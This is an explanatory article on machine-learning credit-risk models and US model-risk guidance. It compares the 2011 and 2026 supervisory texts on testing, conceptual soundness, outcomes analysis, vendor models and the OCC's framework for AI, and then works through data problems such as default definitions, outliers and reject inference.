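# Conceptual soundness and stress testing of machine-learning credit models under US model-risk guidance

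## Credit models, the banks that use them and the agencies that examine them

A credit model is a statistical model that estimates the risk or size of a loss on a loan. The most common kind estimates how likely a borrower is to default, or fail to repay as agreed. Banks fit these models to records of past loans, then apply them to new applicants and existing loans. For decades, most credit models were fairly simple formulas. Many lenders now also use machine learning, in which a computer program uses the data to determine much of the relation between a borrower's circumstances and default, and the developer specifies less of it in advance.

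A bank that relies on a wrong model can lend to people who will not repay and set aside too little money for the losses. US bank supervisors therefore publish guidance on how banks should build, test and review their models. For fifteen years the main text was the "2011 guidance", which the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued in April 2011 and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted in 2017. On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced it with a shorter, expressly non-binding text, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or "2026 guidance". The 2026 guidance covers machine-learning credit models but not generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, and the agencies expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

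### What goes in and what comes out

A credit model uses what a lender knows about an applicant, such as income, debts, payment history and the amount of the loan. *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, lists credit reports, financial statements and transaction histories among the sources, with rent and utility payments as a substitute for applicants who have no credit score. *JevRisk* (2026), a paper on scoring financial risk with a language model, describes the public data of Lending Club, a US peer-to-peer lender. The credit history in those data is a summary of the applicant's credit report, with accounts, balances, inquiries and past-due payments.

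Developers often combine these raw figures before fitting a model. In *Model Validation Practice in Banking*, Sudjianto and Zhang (2024) draw on their experience managing model risk at banks to recommend ratios such as debt-to-income (debt relative to income) and credit utilization (the share of a borrower's credit limits in use). A reviewer can predict whether a higher ratio should raise or lower the estimate, which is much harder with a raw balance.

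What comes out is usually a probability of default (PD), the estimated chance that the borrower defaults within a set period, most often a year. The bank first has to fix what counts as default; a payment 90 days late is a common line. To turn a PD into money it needs two more numbers. Exposure at default (EAD) is the amount the borrower owes at the moment of default, which on a credit card may be well above today's balance, since people in trouble tend to draw on their limits. Loss given default (LGD) is the share of that amount the bank never gets back, after it has sold any collateral and collected what it can. Expected loss is the product:

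expected loss = PD × LGD × EAD

For example, a household borrows $20,000. The bank estimates that the probability of default (PD) over the coming year is 4% and that the household would owe $18,000 if it defaulted. The bank expects to recover 40% of that amount, so the loss given default (LGD) is 60%. The expected loss is 0.04 × 0.60 × $18,000 = $432.

The $432 is an average. On this loan the bank will lose either nothing or about $10,800, but on a thousand such loans it should see about 40 defaults and lose about $432,000. The bank adds up the expected losses on individual loans to get the expected loss for a whole portfolio. Because the PD is multiplied by the balance, an error of one percentage point in the PD changes the expected loss by ten times as much on a loan ten times the size.

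### Three families of model

Banks fit logistic regression, gradient-boosted trees and neural networks to past loans with known outcomes. In their usual form for this task, all three compute a score *z*, which can be any number, and convert it into a probability of default (PD) with the logistic function, PD = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). A score of 0 gives a PD of 50%, and a score of −3 gives 4.7%. The three types of model differ in how they compute *z*.

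Logistic regression adds up the inputs, each multiplied by a fixed weight. With invented weights, the score might be *z* = −4 + 3 × (debt-to-income ratio) + 0.8 × (late payments in the past two years). An applicant with a ratio of 0.40 and no late payments scores −2.8, which corresponds to a PD of 5.7%. One late payment raises the score to −2.0 and the PD to 11.9%. Fitting the model means choosing the weights that make the defaults and repayments in the past data most probable. Anyone can then read the effect of each input from its weight. In this example, each further late payment multiplies the odds of default by about 2.2 for every borrower. If late payments are a worse sign in people who have used up their credit limits, the model misses this unless the developer thinks to add a term for the combination.

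Gradient-boosted trees capture such combinations automatically. A decision tree sorts borrowers by a short series of yes-or-no questions (utilization above 80%? any late payment?) and assigns a number to each final group. One small tree predicts poorly, so the program builds hundreds. It starts from a constant score that matches the average default rate, fits a tree to the remaining errors, adds a fraction of that tree's numbers to the scores, and repeats. A borrower might start at −3.0, gain 0.4 from a tree that singles out high utilization with a late payment, lose 0.1 for a long-held job, and finish at −2.7, a PD of 6.3%. Sudjianto and Zhang point out that one can rewrite the finished model as a linear formula whose inputs are the final groups into which the borrower falls. The arithmetic is therefore as simple as that of logistic regression, though there is far more of it. The PD moves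 in steps as a borrower crosses thresholds, rather than along a smooth curve as in logistic regression.

A neural network passes the inputs through layers of simple units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a fixed non-linear function (a common one replaces negative values with zero) and passes the result to the next layer; the last layer produces *z*. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them in many small steps, each in the direction that reduces the error on past loans. The middle layers in effect build new variables from the inputs, for instance a blend of credit history and transaction behavior that separates good risks from bad better than either does alone. This makes the model harder to interpret. A logistic regression with 30 inputs has 31 parameters to inspect, while a network with the same inputs and two middle layers of 64 units has about 6,200, none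 of which alone gives the effect of income on the PD.

### What banks do with the estimates

The most familiar use is loan approval, where the bank lends to applicants below some level of risk and turns the others down. The same PD can help set the interest rate, which has to cover expected loss, and the credit limit on a card. After making the loan, the bank uses the estimates in calculating its loss reserve, the sum it sets aside for the losses it expects, and its capital, the shareholders' money that has to absorb losses worse than expected. GAO adds that banks use AI to predict defaults across a loan portfolio and to decide when to write off a debt.

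Which errors matter depends on how the bank uses the model. Suppose a model gives every applicant exactly half the true PD, so 2% where the truth is 4% and 5% where it is 10%. A bank that approves the safest 70% of applicants would approve the same people as it would with a perfect model, because the order is right. This ability to put riskier borrowers above safer ones is called rank-ordering. The usual measure of it is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen defaulter has a higher estimated risk than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Halving every PD doesn't change the AUC, but it halves the reserve, so the $432 on the household's loan becomes $216. The model fails on calibration, the agreement between predicted and observed default rates. Conversely, a model that assigns 4% to every borrower in a portfolio where 4% default is perfectly calibrated on average, but it is worthless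 for approvals because it can't rank borrowers by risk.

In the FDIC's version of the 2011 guidance, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, the agencies tied precision and accuracy to models that forecast values, and discriminatory power to models that rank risks. The 2026 guidance keeps only the general idea that a bank should judge a model's performance against its objectives and business use. The older distinction is still standard statistical practice, and a reviewer who ignores it can approve a model for setting reserves because it has a good AUC, even though AUC measures only how well the model ranks risks and is no evidence that the reserves will be accurate.

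It is hard to tell how many US banks use machine learning for credit modeling, because the available surveys count AI of every kind. A 2025 Census Bureau working paper, *U.S. Banks’ Artificial Intelligence and Small Business Lending*, used confidential responses to the Bureau's business survey to put the share of banks using AI at 14% in 2017 and 43% in 2019. Even the later figure is now seven years old. Banks that used more AI lent more to distant small businesses, about which they had less personal knowledge, and saw lower default rates among those borrowers. The paper used banks' distance from AI vendors as a source of variation in adoption to test whether AI was the cause, and concluded that the effect on distant lending was probably causal.

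A more recent survey is the *Annual Survey of Community Banks* (2026) from the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS), the umbrella group of the state agencies. About 53% of responding banks said they were piloting AI or using it to a limited extent in specific functions, which could mean a chatbot or a fraud filter as easily as a PD model. AI in some form is clearly commonplace at US banks, but neither survey gives the share that uses machine learning in loan decisions. There is reason to think that share is lower, because financial institutions told GAO that they were slower to adopt AI where they needed high reliability or had to explain the result.

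### Model risk and effective challenge

Model risk is the potential for harm from relying on a model. The Federal Reserve and two other agencies currently define it as the potential for adverse financial consequences from decisions based on a model's output. The 2011 definition was slightly broader and included damage to a bank's reputation.

The 2011 guidance traced model risk to two main causes. A model may contain an error, anywhere from the choice of data to the computer code, or a bank may misuse a sound model. For example, if a bank fits a PD model to salaried people with credit cards and then applies it to restaurant owners who want business loans, the estimates may be badly off even though the mathematics is correct. The FDIC version noted that banks can also misuse a model without deciding to, when markets or customers change but the model does not. The 2026 guidance still warns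 that even an accurate model carries high risk if a bank misapplies it.

The main defense in both texts is "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by people who understand the model, are objective about it, and can get it changed. The 2011 guidance described this in terms of incentives, competence and influence. The 2026 guidance calls for much the same qualities, which it describes as expertise, independence and standing in the organization. All three are necessary, because an expert whose bonus depends on the model's launch is poorly placed to challenge it, as is an independent analyst whom management can ignore.

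The 2011 guidance warned that a model's users are less likely to challenge a result that favors them. This concern applies with some force to credit. A lending team whose pay depends on volume will complain loudly about a model that rejects good customers, but has little reason to complain about one that understates the PD on loans the team wants to make. Those loans look profitable until the defaults arrive, perhaps years later. The incentive remains, although the 2026 guidance omits this passage and treats users' comments as a help to model development and use.

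### Examination by supervisors, and validation by the bank

A bank's federal examiner depends on its charter. The OCC charters and supervises national banks and federal savings associations. The Federal Reserve supervises state-chartered banks that have joined the Federal Reserve System, and the FDIC supervises those that have not. The Federal Reserve also supervises the holding companies that own banks, so a large group may well have OCC examiners in its national bank and Federal Reserve examiners at the parent. State-chartered banks are also supervised by state agencies. In *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, Pape (2026) reported in September that these state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks and that their umbrella group had published questions, documents and risk tiers for examiners to use when inspecting AI.

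Officials at the federal agencies told GAO that they typically look at AI within broader examinations, and only when they identify it as a relevant risk during planning. Examiners reviewing a credit model rely largely on the bank's documents: its inventory entry for the model, the developers' documentation, the reports of the bank's reviewers, and comparisons of predicted with actual defaults. They can ask for further analysis, but they do not ordinarily rebuild the model. If the bank has rated the model as low risk, it may evaluate the model less often and apply lighter controls, which leaves examiners fewer documents to review. When the OCC reviewed AI at seven large banks between 2019 and 2023, it found risk management satisfactory at many of them, but some had rated their AI and machine-learning models as low risk.

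According to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which relays a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, OCC and Federal Reserve examiners are asking about AI in routine examinations. The questions cover governance, client data, vendors and whether a bank can shut a system down. The regulators are reportedly asking only to gather information. Their questions concern control over AI systems far more than the accuracy of default estimates.

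That second task, called validation, falls first to the bank. People independent enough to judge the model review it critically before and during use. These reviewers may be employees or outside consultants. Sudjianto and Zhang note that developers can do some of the testing, provided that independent people then review it critically. Validation normally comes before first use, though the 2026 guidance allows a bank to start using a model early in urgent cases if it compensates with limits on use or closer monitoring. Internal audit checks whether the bank's process for managing model risk works, without repeating the validation.

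"The model failed review" can thus refer to a bank's validation or to a supervisory examination. If the model failed validation, the bank's own reviewers found a fault, and the bank has to decide whether to repair the model, restrict it or drop it. An examiner judges how the bank manages its risks rather than passing or failing individual models. The examiner may issue a finding against the bank, although a departure from the 2026 guidance is not by itself a ground for criticism. A bank whose validators reject a bad PD model before launch gives its examiner evidence that its effective challenge works. However, the examiner may write up a model that passed a superficial validation.

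## What the guidance of 2011 and 2026 asks of a credit model

For fifteen years, a bank could judge whether a validation was superficial by comparing it with the 2011 guidance, which described the tests one by one. The 2026 guidance covers the same stages of a model's life in about a third of the length, and much of what the agencies cut was detail about testing. Both documents set out what the agencies consider sound practice, and neither is a regulation.

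### What counts as a model

In 2011 the agencies defined a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. They included methods whose inputs were partly or wholly expert judgment, provided the output was quantitative. The 2026 definition covers only "complex" methods, though the agencies gave no test for complexity. It also drops mathematical theories from the list and excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them.

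Three lending examples show roughly what the new definition of a model covers. A bank that turns down every applicant whose debts exceed half of income, because a committee once picked that figure, is applying a rule, which is outside the definition. If a developer fits a logistic regression and converts its weights into a table of points for branch staff to add up, the table is still a model because it rests on statistical theory. Gradient-boosted trees are also covered, even though an algorithm chooses every split without an economist's theory behind it, because a footnote in the 2026 guidance applies the principles to AI models that are neither generative nor agentic. Agentic AI is software that takes actions toward a goal with some independence, whereas an ordinary model only returns an estimate.

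A week after the change, the law firm Orrick compared the two texts in *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). Orrick suggests that banks may now be able to drop methods with qualitative inputs from their model inventories. An example would be a business-loan rating in which a loan officer grades the quality of a company's management. That reading may be too broad. The agencies still recommend using actual outcomes to check models that rely substantially on expert judgment, so they can't have meant to exclude all of them.

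### Which banks, and how much work for each model

A bank below the $30 billion mark may still come within the 2026 guidance if its models are numerous and complex, or if it does business outside traditional community banking. A $12 billion bank that uses boosted trees to lend to small businesses online nationwide could well be covered. Not every regulator set a threshold for the 2011 guidance, but the FDIC set a far lower one. The FDIC did not expect that guidance to apply to banks under $1 billion that it supervised, unless their use of models was significant, complex or unusually risky.

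Within a bank, the amount of work on a model now depends on the model's materiality. The 2011 text had a paragraph on this, but the 2026 text bases materiality on two things, model exposure and purpose. Model exposure is how much the model's output matters to the bank's decisions, and a bank can measure it by, for example, the size of the portfolio. Purpose is a judgment about what the model is for. The agencies generally see more risk in models that help meet regulatory requirements or manage financial risk. Either exposure or purpose can make a model material. Separately, a model's inherent risk rises with its complexity, the number of assumptions it needs and the weaknesses of its data.

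A PD model that sets reserves on $4 billion of small-business loans has high model exposure and an important purpose. It therefore warrants rigorous oversight whether it is a logistic regression or a boosted-tree model, though the boosted-tree model carries more inherent risk. If another PD model only decides which existing customers receive a letter about a $20 million pilot product, the bank may deem it immaterial. The bank then only has to keep that model on a list, monitor its performance and watch for conditions that would make it material.

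Portfolio size is a crude measure of model exposure. A $400 million portfolio could hold 20,000 loans of $20,000 or 40 loans of $10 million, and one badly wrong PD matters far more in the second case. The agencies give portfolio size only as an example, so a bank may also consider how concentrated its balances are, but the agencies don't prompt it to. Each bank also rates its own models, and some of the large banks in the OCC's review had rated their AI models as low risk.

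### Testing, small changes and extreme inputs

The two texts differ most on testing. In the 2011 guidance, the agencies told developers to check a model's accuracy, show that it was robust and stable, and study its behavior over a range of input values. They also told developers to test the model under market conditions outside ordinary expectations and find where it became unreliable. One sentence dealt directly with inputs at the edge of the data: "Extreme values for inputs should be evaluated to identify any boundaries of model effectiveness."

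Suppose a developer fits a PD model to business loans of between $10,000 and $500,000, and the bank then receives an application for $3 million. The model will return a PD because its formula accepts any loan amount, but that PD may not be meaningful. Under the 2011 text, the developer should have considered whether the model works for loans of that size before the bank used it.

The agencies returned to the subject in their pages on validation and described two procedures. In sensitivity analysis, the bank makes small changes to inputs or parameters and checks that the output moves by about as much as expected. An unexpectedly large jump can indicate an unstable model, and changing several inputs together can expose unintended interactions. In model stress testing, the bank runs the model over a wide range of values, including extreme ones, to find the range of inputs the model can handle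 and the conditions in which it becomes unstable or inaccurate. Management was to plan its response to the results, which could be to change the model, rely on it less, limit its use or build another. If a model worked only within certain ranges, the bank was to monitor how close actual inputs came to the limits.

The agencies wrote in 2011 that developers "should" evaluate extreme values and that banks "should" use sensitivity analysis where it suited the model. They wrote only that banks "benefit from" model stress testing, so the 2011 guidance did not require it.

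The 2026 text does not mention extreme input values, sensitivity analysis, or model stress testing. Its examples of testing are out-of-sample tests (on loans the developer did not use to fit the model), out-of-time tests (on loans from another period), comparisons with other assumptions and methods, and a critical review of the data. The rigor of testing should match the model's complexity and materiality, and less material models may get less rigorous testing.

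The omitted tests are still relevant, because the agencies expect a validation to identify a model's limitations and write that effective use depends on understanding them. It is hard to see how a bank could know the limits of a complex PD model on a large portfolio without trying inputs near those limits. A validator who wants the $3 million test can cite those passages, but a developer who is short of time can now reply that the guidance never mentions the test, which would have been false in 2011. Only the 2011 guidance explicitly called for testing extreme inputs and for sensitivity analysis. Both continue as professional practice, and the agencies noted in 2011 that many of the activities they described were already common in the industry.

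### Judging the design when there is no theory

Conceptual soundness is the quality of a model's design, assumptions, data choices and construction, as shown by evidence. In 2011 the agencies wanted published research and sound industry practice to generally support a model's theory and logic. They also wanted validators to compare the model with alternative theories, examine the choice of variables, and check that the data reasonably represented the bank's portfolio.

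A developer of a logistic regression can meet this standard fairly naturally. For example, the weight on the debt-to-income ratio should be positive because borrowers with heavy debts have less to spare when their income falls. A developer of boosted trees can defend the choice of inputs the same way, but has no theory of why the program split utilization at 81% in the fortieth tree.

The 2026 guidance keeps the review of design, assumptions, judgments and data selection, but states that studying the theoretical construction may be less practical for some models than "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models". An interpretability measure is a figure that describes how the model uses its inputs, such as how many percentage points a late payment added to one applicant's PD. Benchmarking means comparing the model's estimates with those from another model or data source.

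Suppose a bank fits a logistic regression to the same loans as its boosted-tree model. The average PDs are nearly equal, at 4.0% and 4.1%, but for borrowers who combine high utilization with a recent late payment, the regression gives 11% and the trees give 19%. The validator can therefore check how many borrowers in that group defaulted.

The 2011 guidance already covered benchmarking, mainly under ongoing monitoring, and suggested vendors' models and credit-bureau data as benchmarks for credit models. It also warned that a close match is evidence in favor of a model but should not give the bank too much comfort. The agencies have since dropped that warning, which matters a good deal for credit. If the loan records contain hardly any large loans, a regression and a boosted-tree model fitted to them can agree almost perfectly while both understate the risk of large loans.

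### Comparing estimates with what happened

Outcomes analysis, which took up more than a page of the 2011 text, compares a model's estimates with actual results. The agencies recommended a range of tests because no single test checks both rank-ordering and calibration well. They described back-testing, in which a bank compares forecasts with outcomes from a period the developer did not use to build the model, generally allowing a margin for chance. They also recommended early-warning measures starting soon after launch, and running the old and new versions in parallel whenever a bank adjusted a model. Orrick lists the last two recommendations among the passages the agencies dropped.

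The 2026 guidance is looser than the 2011 guidance on back-testing. In 2011 the agencies wrote that good results on a holdout sample, meaning data set aside during development, were no substitute for back-testing. The 2026 guidance counts testing during development as a form of outcomes analysis, alongside back-testing and outlier analysis. If a developer fits a model to four-fifths of a bank's loans from 2021 to 2023 and checks it against the remaining fifth, both groups of loans come from the same economy, so the check can't show how the model would perform in a different one. The 2011 guidance called for back-testing as well, whereas under the 2026 guidance the choice of analysis depends on the model's objectives, its method and the available data.

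Neither the 2011 nor the 2026 guidance tells banks to weight errors by loan size. The 2011 guidance asked banks to investigate discrepancies that were significant in magnitude or frequency, and the 2026 guidance refers to errors that are material or persistently outside the bank's own thresholds. A bank could satisfy either by comparing the number of defaults with the number predicted, without checking whether the unexpected defaults were on its largest loans.

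### How often to review

Under the 2011 guidance, a bank was to review every model at least once a year to establish whether it was working as intended and whether earlier validation was still sufficient. The review could simply affirm the earlier work, so the guidance did not demand annual validation, though it is often remembered as doing so. The agencies thought it good practice to repeat the full validation at some fixed interval, but they left the interval to the bank.

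The misreading was common enough that the OCC issued a clarification for community banks in 2025. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the new guidance, quotes the clarification's central point that the existing guidance did not require those banks to validate their models every year. The 2026 text sets no annual review, and timing depends on the model's purpose and method, how often and how much it changes, and the limits of the data. This is sensible in principle for a PD model, because a model that the bank refits each quarter needs attention more often than one it has left alone. The risk is in years when few borrowers default and nothing seems to call for a review. The 2026 text omits the 2011 text's description of validation as an important check in such periods, when loss estimates can become too optimistic.

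### Models from vendors

Many banks buy credit scores or whole PD models. The vendor may keep the code, the training data and the method secret, so the bank may be responsible for decisions based on a score or model it can't fully inspect.

Under the 2011 guidance, a bank using a vendor's model should require evidence of how the vendor built it, test results, and a clear account of where its use might be problematic. The bank should find out what data the vendor had used and judge how well they matched its own situation. If the bank could not see the code, it might have to rely more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking, which need only the model's outputs. It should also keep comparing the model's predictions with its own borrowers' defaults, and have a plan in case the vendor withdrew the product.

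In the 2026 guidance, the agencies acknowledge that a vendor may not give a bank its code, data or methodology, but say the principles still apply. Sound practice includes understanding the vendor model's conceptual soundness, design, development data and performance, and comparing its estimates with outcomes over time. A bank should also document, justify and evaluate any changes the vendor makes to the model for that bank. The agencies dropped the 2011 list of things to demand from vendors, the call for a contingency plan and the suggestion to fall back on sensitivity analysis.

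A bank that follows the remaining guidance on vendor models can catch a serious mismatch between the vendor's data and its own loans. Suppose a vendor built its PD model on business loans averaging $60,000, and the bank's loans average $900,000. The bank will learn this before it signs if it asks about the development data, as the current text suggests, but not if it looks only at the vendor's headline AUC.

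### What else the agencies withdrew

The OCC rescinded four documents in April 2026: its copy of the 2011 guidance, a 2021 statement on models that detect money laundering, a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring, and the booklet on models from its handbook for examiners.

The 1997 bulletin was the only one of the four devoted to credit scoring. In the accompanying release, the OCC (1997) warned banks against using scoring models for products and customers they weren't designed for. It also warned against excessive overrides, in which loan officers approve or reject applicants against the score. The OCC told examiners to find out whether a bank used scoring models and to review its policies for them. It was also concerned about characteristics in the models that might discriminate unlawfully. According to a news report from the time, American Banker's *OCC Bulletin Cautions Bankers About Applying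 Credit Scoring Models*, the bulletin also recommended comparing the actual performance of loans with what the bank had expected.

Much of this survives elsewhere. The 2026 guidance covers misapplied models and comparing predictions with outcomes, and withdrawing a bulletin does not change the fair-lending statutes. The main loss is the advice on overrides, which the 2011 guidance had repeated. Overrides are useful evidence about a credit model. If loan officers keep rejecting large loans that the model rates as safe, and the ones they approve default more often than predicted, the officers know something that the model leaves out.

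The OCC's examiner booklet *Model Risk Management* (2021) is no longer in effect, but it is the best record of what OCC examiners looked for in AI models under the old regime. It acknowledged that conceptual soundness could be difficult to evaluate for AI because the theory and logic might not be transparent, but it did not lower the standard for lending. The explanation a bank needed depended on how it used the model. For significant decisions, such as credit underwriting, the bank was to have a "thorough understanding of how the model arrived at its conclusions".

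An examiner reviewing a boosted-tree PD model would therefore have asked management how its staff had tried to understand the model, what limitations they had found, and what controls made up for those limitations. The booklet also directed examiners to determine whether the validation had verified the model's stability, its accuracy and its performance over the range of inputs, and had looked for bias in the data and the results. It listed sensitivity analysis and stress testing among the usual parts of a review of conceptual soundness. For a purchased model, examiners were to judge whether the bank had enough documentation to validate it, and a vendor's own validation report was not to be "taken at face value".

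### Boosted trees, language-model agents and "super intelligence"

The April guidance left generative and agentic AI to each bank's general risk management. OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), issued on 4 November as Bulletin 2026-54, is a framework for OCC examiners reviewing banks' use of what it calls "super intelligence", or SI. The term follows an executive order from the same autumn and covers everything that the law previously called artificial intelligence, together with the technology's promise and potential. It therefore includes generative and agentic AI as well as a boosted-tree model that estimates defaults on car loans.

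The April 2026 guidance covers a boosted-tree PD model, including everything described above about materiality, soundness and outcomes. The OCC states in its first footnote that the principles of that guidance apply to SI models that are neither generative nor agentic, and that the framework is "more applicable" to those that are. A boosted-tree PD model is neither, because it only returns a number, so the framework is not necessarily the main text for it.

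A language-model agent might read a loan application, ask the customer for missing documents, decide whether to lend, and pay out the loan. Such an agent is both generative and agentic, so the 2026 guidance doesn't cover it. If the bank has a national charter, its OCC examiner can use the framework, which lists credit decisions among the uses it concerns. The framework is the OCC's alone, so it doesn't direct examiners at the Federal Reserve or the FDIC.

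The law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) goes through the framework's sixteen components. The bank might document what the lending agent may do, which data and systems it may access, and when a person must step in. A person could approve each loan before it goes out, or could watch the agent and be able to stop it. Some principles of model risk management may still be instructive, but the bank can adapt them to a system that may give different answers to the same question and that an outside provider may keep updating. Monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause material harm. Covering both would be just as useful for an ordinary PD model on a portfolio with a few very large loans, and the April guidance has no equivalent.

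The two texts also grade risk differently. In the April guidance, complexity raises a model's inherent risk. In the framework, the OCC suggests classifying a system by the consequences of failure, the authority the bank has given it and the degree of human oversight, rather than by technical sophistication. The OCC gives the example of a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions, which may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafts.

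One loan may involve both kinds of system. Suppose the lending agent calls the bank's boosted-tree model for a PD and then makes its decision. The natural reading is that the April guidance covers the PD model but not the agent. This division is harder to apply if the language model also reads the applicant's bank statements and passes an income figure to the PD model. An error in that figure is then an input error in a covered model, whose validators should care about data quality, but it comes from a system the guidance doesn't cover. The April text also doesn't define "agentic", so it isn't obvious whether a PD model becomes an agent when a bank automatically approves everyone with a PD below 3%. It probably doesn't, since the model still only supplies a number to a fixed rule.

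Like the guidance, the framework sets no requirements. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Banks will surely still read it to learn what examiners are likely to ask, as they did with the 2021 booklet.

### Was it right to replace the 2011 text?

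The case for the change rests mainly on how examiners and banks used the old guidance. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the guidance was widely seen as too prescriptive yet unclear in important places, and examiners long treated it as if it had the force of law. Orrick gives a similar account and adds that banks had invested heavily in regular validation cycles, documentation and organizational structures to satisfy the guidance. The agencies cited industry feedback and advances in modeling.

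Both firms advise financial companies, so their accounts lean toward the banks' view. The OCC's clarification on annual validation is better evidence, because the regulator itself had to correct a stricter reading of the text. The 2011 guidance, however, already called for banks to adapt it to their size and use of models, and allowed a bank with few, simple models to do much less. If examiners ignored that passage, the problem was partly in how they examined banks, and a shorter text doesn't by itself fix that.

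Critics have concentrated on the AI that the new guidance leaves out. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, objects that the agencies stopped applying the old text to language models without putting anything in its place. It accepts that the text fitted those models badly and that removing it was reasonable. It also explains that the 2011 text was written because, before the 2008 crisis, banks had relied on complex models that underestimated how badly losses would move together under extreme stress, and too few independent people had challenged those models. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argued that banks must face the risks with or without guidance. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, held that examiners already have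 some tools for overseeing AI. Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, reported in September that state attorneys general want Congress to take the opposite approach from the federal agencies. All of these articles predate the OCC's framework, which fills part of the gap for the banks that the OCC supervises.

The complaint about a vacuum has little force for an ordinary PD model, because the guidance still covers such models. The more relevant objection is that the guidance is now less detailed. A validator who disagreed with a lending department could once cite a sentence about extreme inputs, or the annual review, but now has to argue from general principles. Good validation teams at large banks will run the tests anyway. The change is more likely to matter where the team is weak or overruled, which is also where a bad model is most likely to get through.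 However, a team with fewer routine reviews of trivial models has more time for models that could do damage. Neither the law firms nor American Banker's article gives figures that would help determine which effect is larger.

In April the agencies also said they planned to issue, "in the near future", a request for information on model risk management and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. They had made a similar request once before, as ABA Banking Journal's *Agencies Seek Information on Banks’ Use of AI, Machine Learning* (2021) reported. The consultancy CRA still called the new request "planned" on 9 July 2026, in *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), and the agencies do not appear to have issued it by early December.

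## Reviewing whether a machine-learning model's design is sound

The agencies may say more about AI once they have asked their questions. Until then, each bank has to work out how to show that a machine-learning credit model's design is sound. Most of this work comes before anyone looks at accuracy. A reviewer goes through the developer's choices in roughly the order the developer made them and looks for evidence for each one. The order matters because a mistake in an early choice, such as the definition of default, affects everything after it. Good test results won't reveal the mistake because the test data contain it too.

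FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026) describes how large banks handle many of these steps for consumer loans. FinRegLab, a nonprofit research organization, drafted the framework with banks in a working group that the OCC convened. Because banks helped draft it, the framework is a good record of their practice but not a neutral judgment of whether that practice is good enough.

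### The event the model predicts

A probability-of-default (PD) model needs a target that suits its use. The target is an event that either did or did not happen to each past borrower within a fixed period. Suppose a bank makes three-year business loans on which the borrower pays only interest in the first year. Of 1,000 such loans, 10 default in the first year and 60 in the second. A model of default within twelve months will correctly give an average PD of 1%. If the bank uses that figure to set a reserve for the whole life of the loans, it will set aside far too little, because the figure excludes defaults after the first year.

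Reviewers should also check the records behind the target. A lender that extends the due date for a struggling borrower may never record a default. Banks have more reason to renegotiate a $5 million loan than a $20,000 one, so large loans can show a low default rate for reasons largely unrelated to risk. A reviewer can read a sample of files on extended loans and estimate how many would have defaulted without the extension.

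Limits in the data sometimes force a compromise in how default is defined. For *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner and Spiess (2023) worked with FinRegLab to build models of credit-card default from a US credit bureau's records. They counted a person as a defaulter if, within 24 months of opening a card, that person fell severely behind on any card, had card debt written off or went bankrupt. The data did not distinguish between cards, so someone who repaid the new card but defaulted on an old one counted as a defaulter. This does little harm when comparing methods, because all the models had the same target, but a card issuer that used this definition to set its reserves would probably overstate its own losses.

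### Borrowers missing from the data

The loans in the data should resemble the loans the bank will make. FinRegLab recommends checking the share of defaulters in each segment and over time, because a large dataset can still contain few defaults in some segments. For example, a bank with 20,000 past loans and a 4% default rate has 800 defaults. If only 200 of those loans went to restaurants, the same rate gives eight restaurant defaults, too few to tell a risky restaurant from a safe one.

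Removing outliers during data cleaning can shrink a segment that already has few loans. Sudjianto and Zhang describe a common rule that flags as an outlier any value more than 1.5 times the interquartile range above the third quartile. If a quarter of a bank's loans are below $20,000 and a quarter are above $60,000, the rule flags every loan over $120,000. Some of those figures may be typing errors, but most will be real loans to larger businesses. Sudjianto and Zhang advise looking at flagged values in context before capping or removing them. A reviewer should ask for a list of the loans the developer removed, with their balances, because 1% of the loans could account for 20% of the total balance.

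When only 4% of borrowers default, a model can fit the data well overall while fitting defaulters poorly, so some developers give each defaulter extra weight. Rida (2019), in *Machine and Deep Learning for Credit Scoring*, points out that a model fitted this way no longer predicts real probabilities. If each defaulter counts ten times, the model's odds of default come out about ten times too high, and a borrower with a true PD of 4% gets about 29%. Borrowers are still ranked in the same order, and the developer can correct the probabilities by dividing the odds by ten, but must remember to do so.

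The hardest problem is that the bank knows loan outcomes only for the applicants it approved. Suppose 1,000 people with a recent bankruptcy applied for loans, and loan officers approved the 100 who could show large savings, which the bank did not record in its data. Five of the 100 defaulted. A model fitted to these records will estimate a 5% probability of default for applicants with a recent bankruptcy. The bank then automates its approvals, lends to all 1,000 such applicants the next year and expects 50 defaults. If the 900 without large savings default at 20% and the other 100 still default at 5%, the bank will have 185 defaults.

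This bias arises when loan officers base their decisions on information that the data omit. They tend to have more such information in business lending, where an officer may have visited the premises and met the owner, than in credit card lending. If the bank had approved applicants only on the basis of recorded inputs, and the model used all of those inputs, the approved applicants with any given set of values would be a representative sample of everyone with those values, though there might be few or none of them.

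Reject inference means estimating how rejected applicants would have performed. FinRegLab regards it as complex but important for a lender that wants to reach beyond its usual customers. A bank can give extra weight to approved applicants who resemble the rejected ones, but this corrects only for differences in the recorded inputs, so it would not help with the missing savings. It can also buy credit-bureau data on how the people it rejected repaid other lenders, though those lenders may have picked the best of them. The cleanest evidence comes from approving a small random sample of applicants whom the bank would normally reject. This costs money in defaults, so a bank might do it with $2,000 card limits but is unlikely to do it with $5 million loans.

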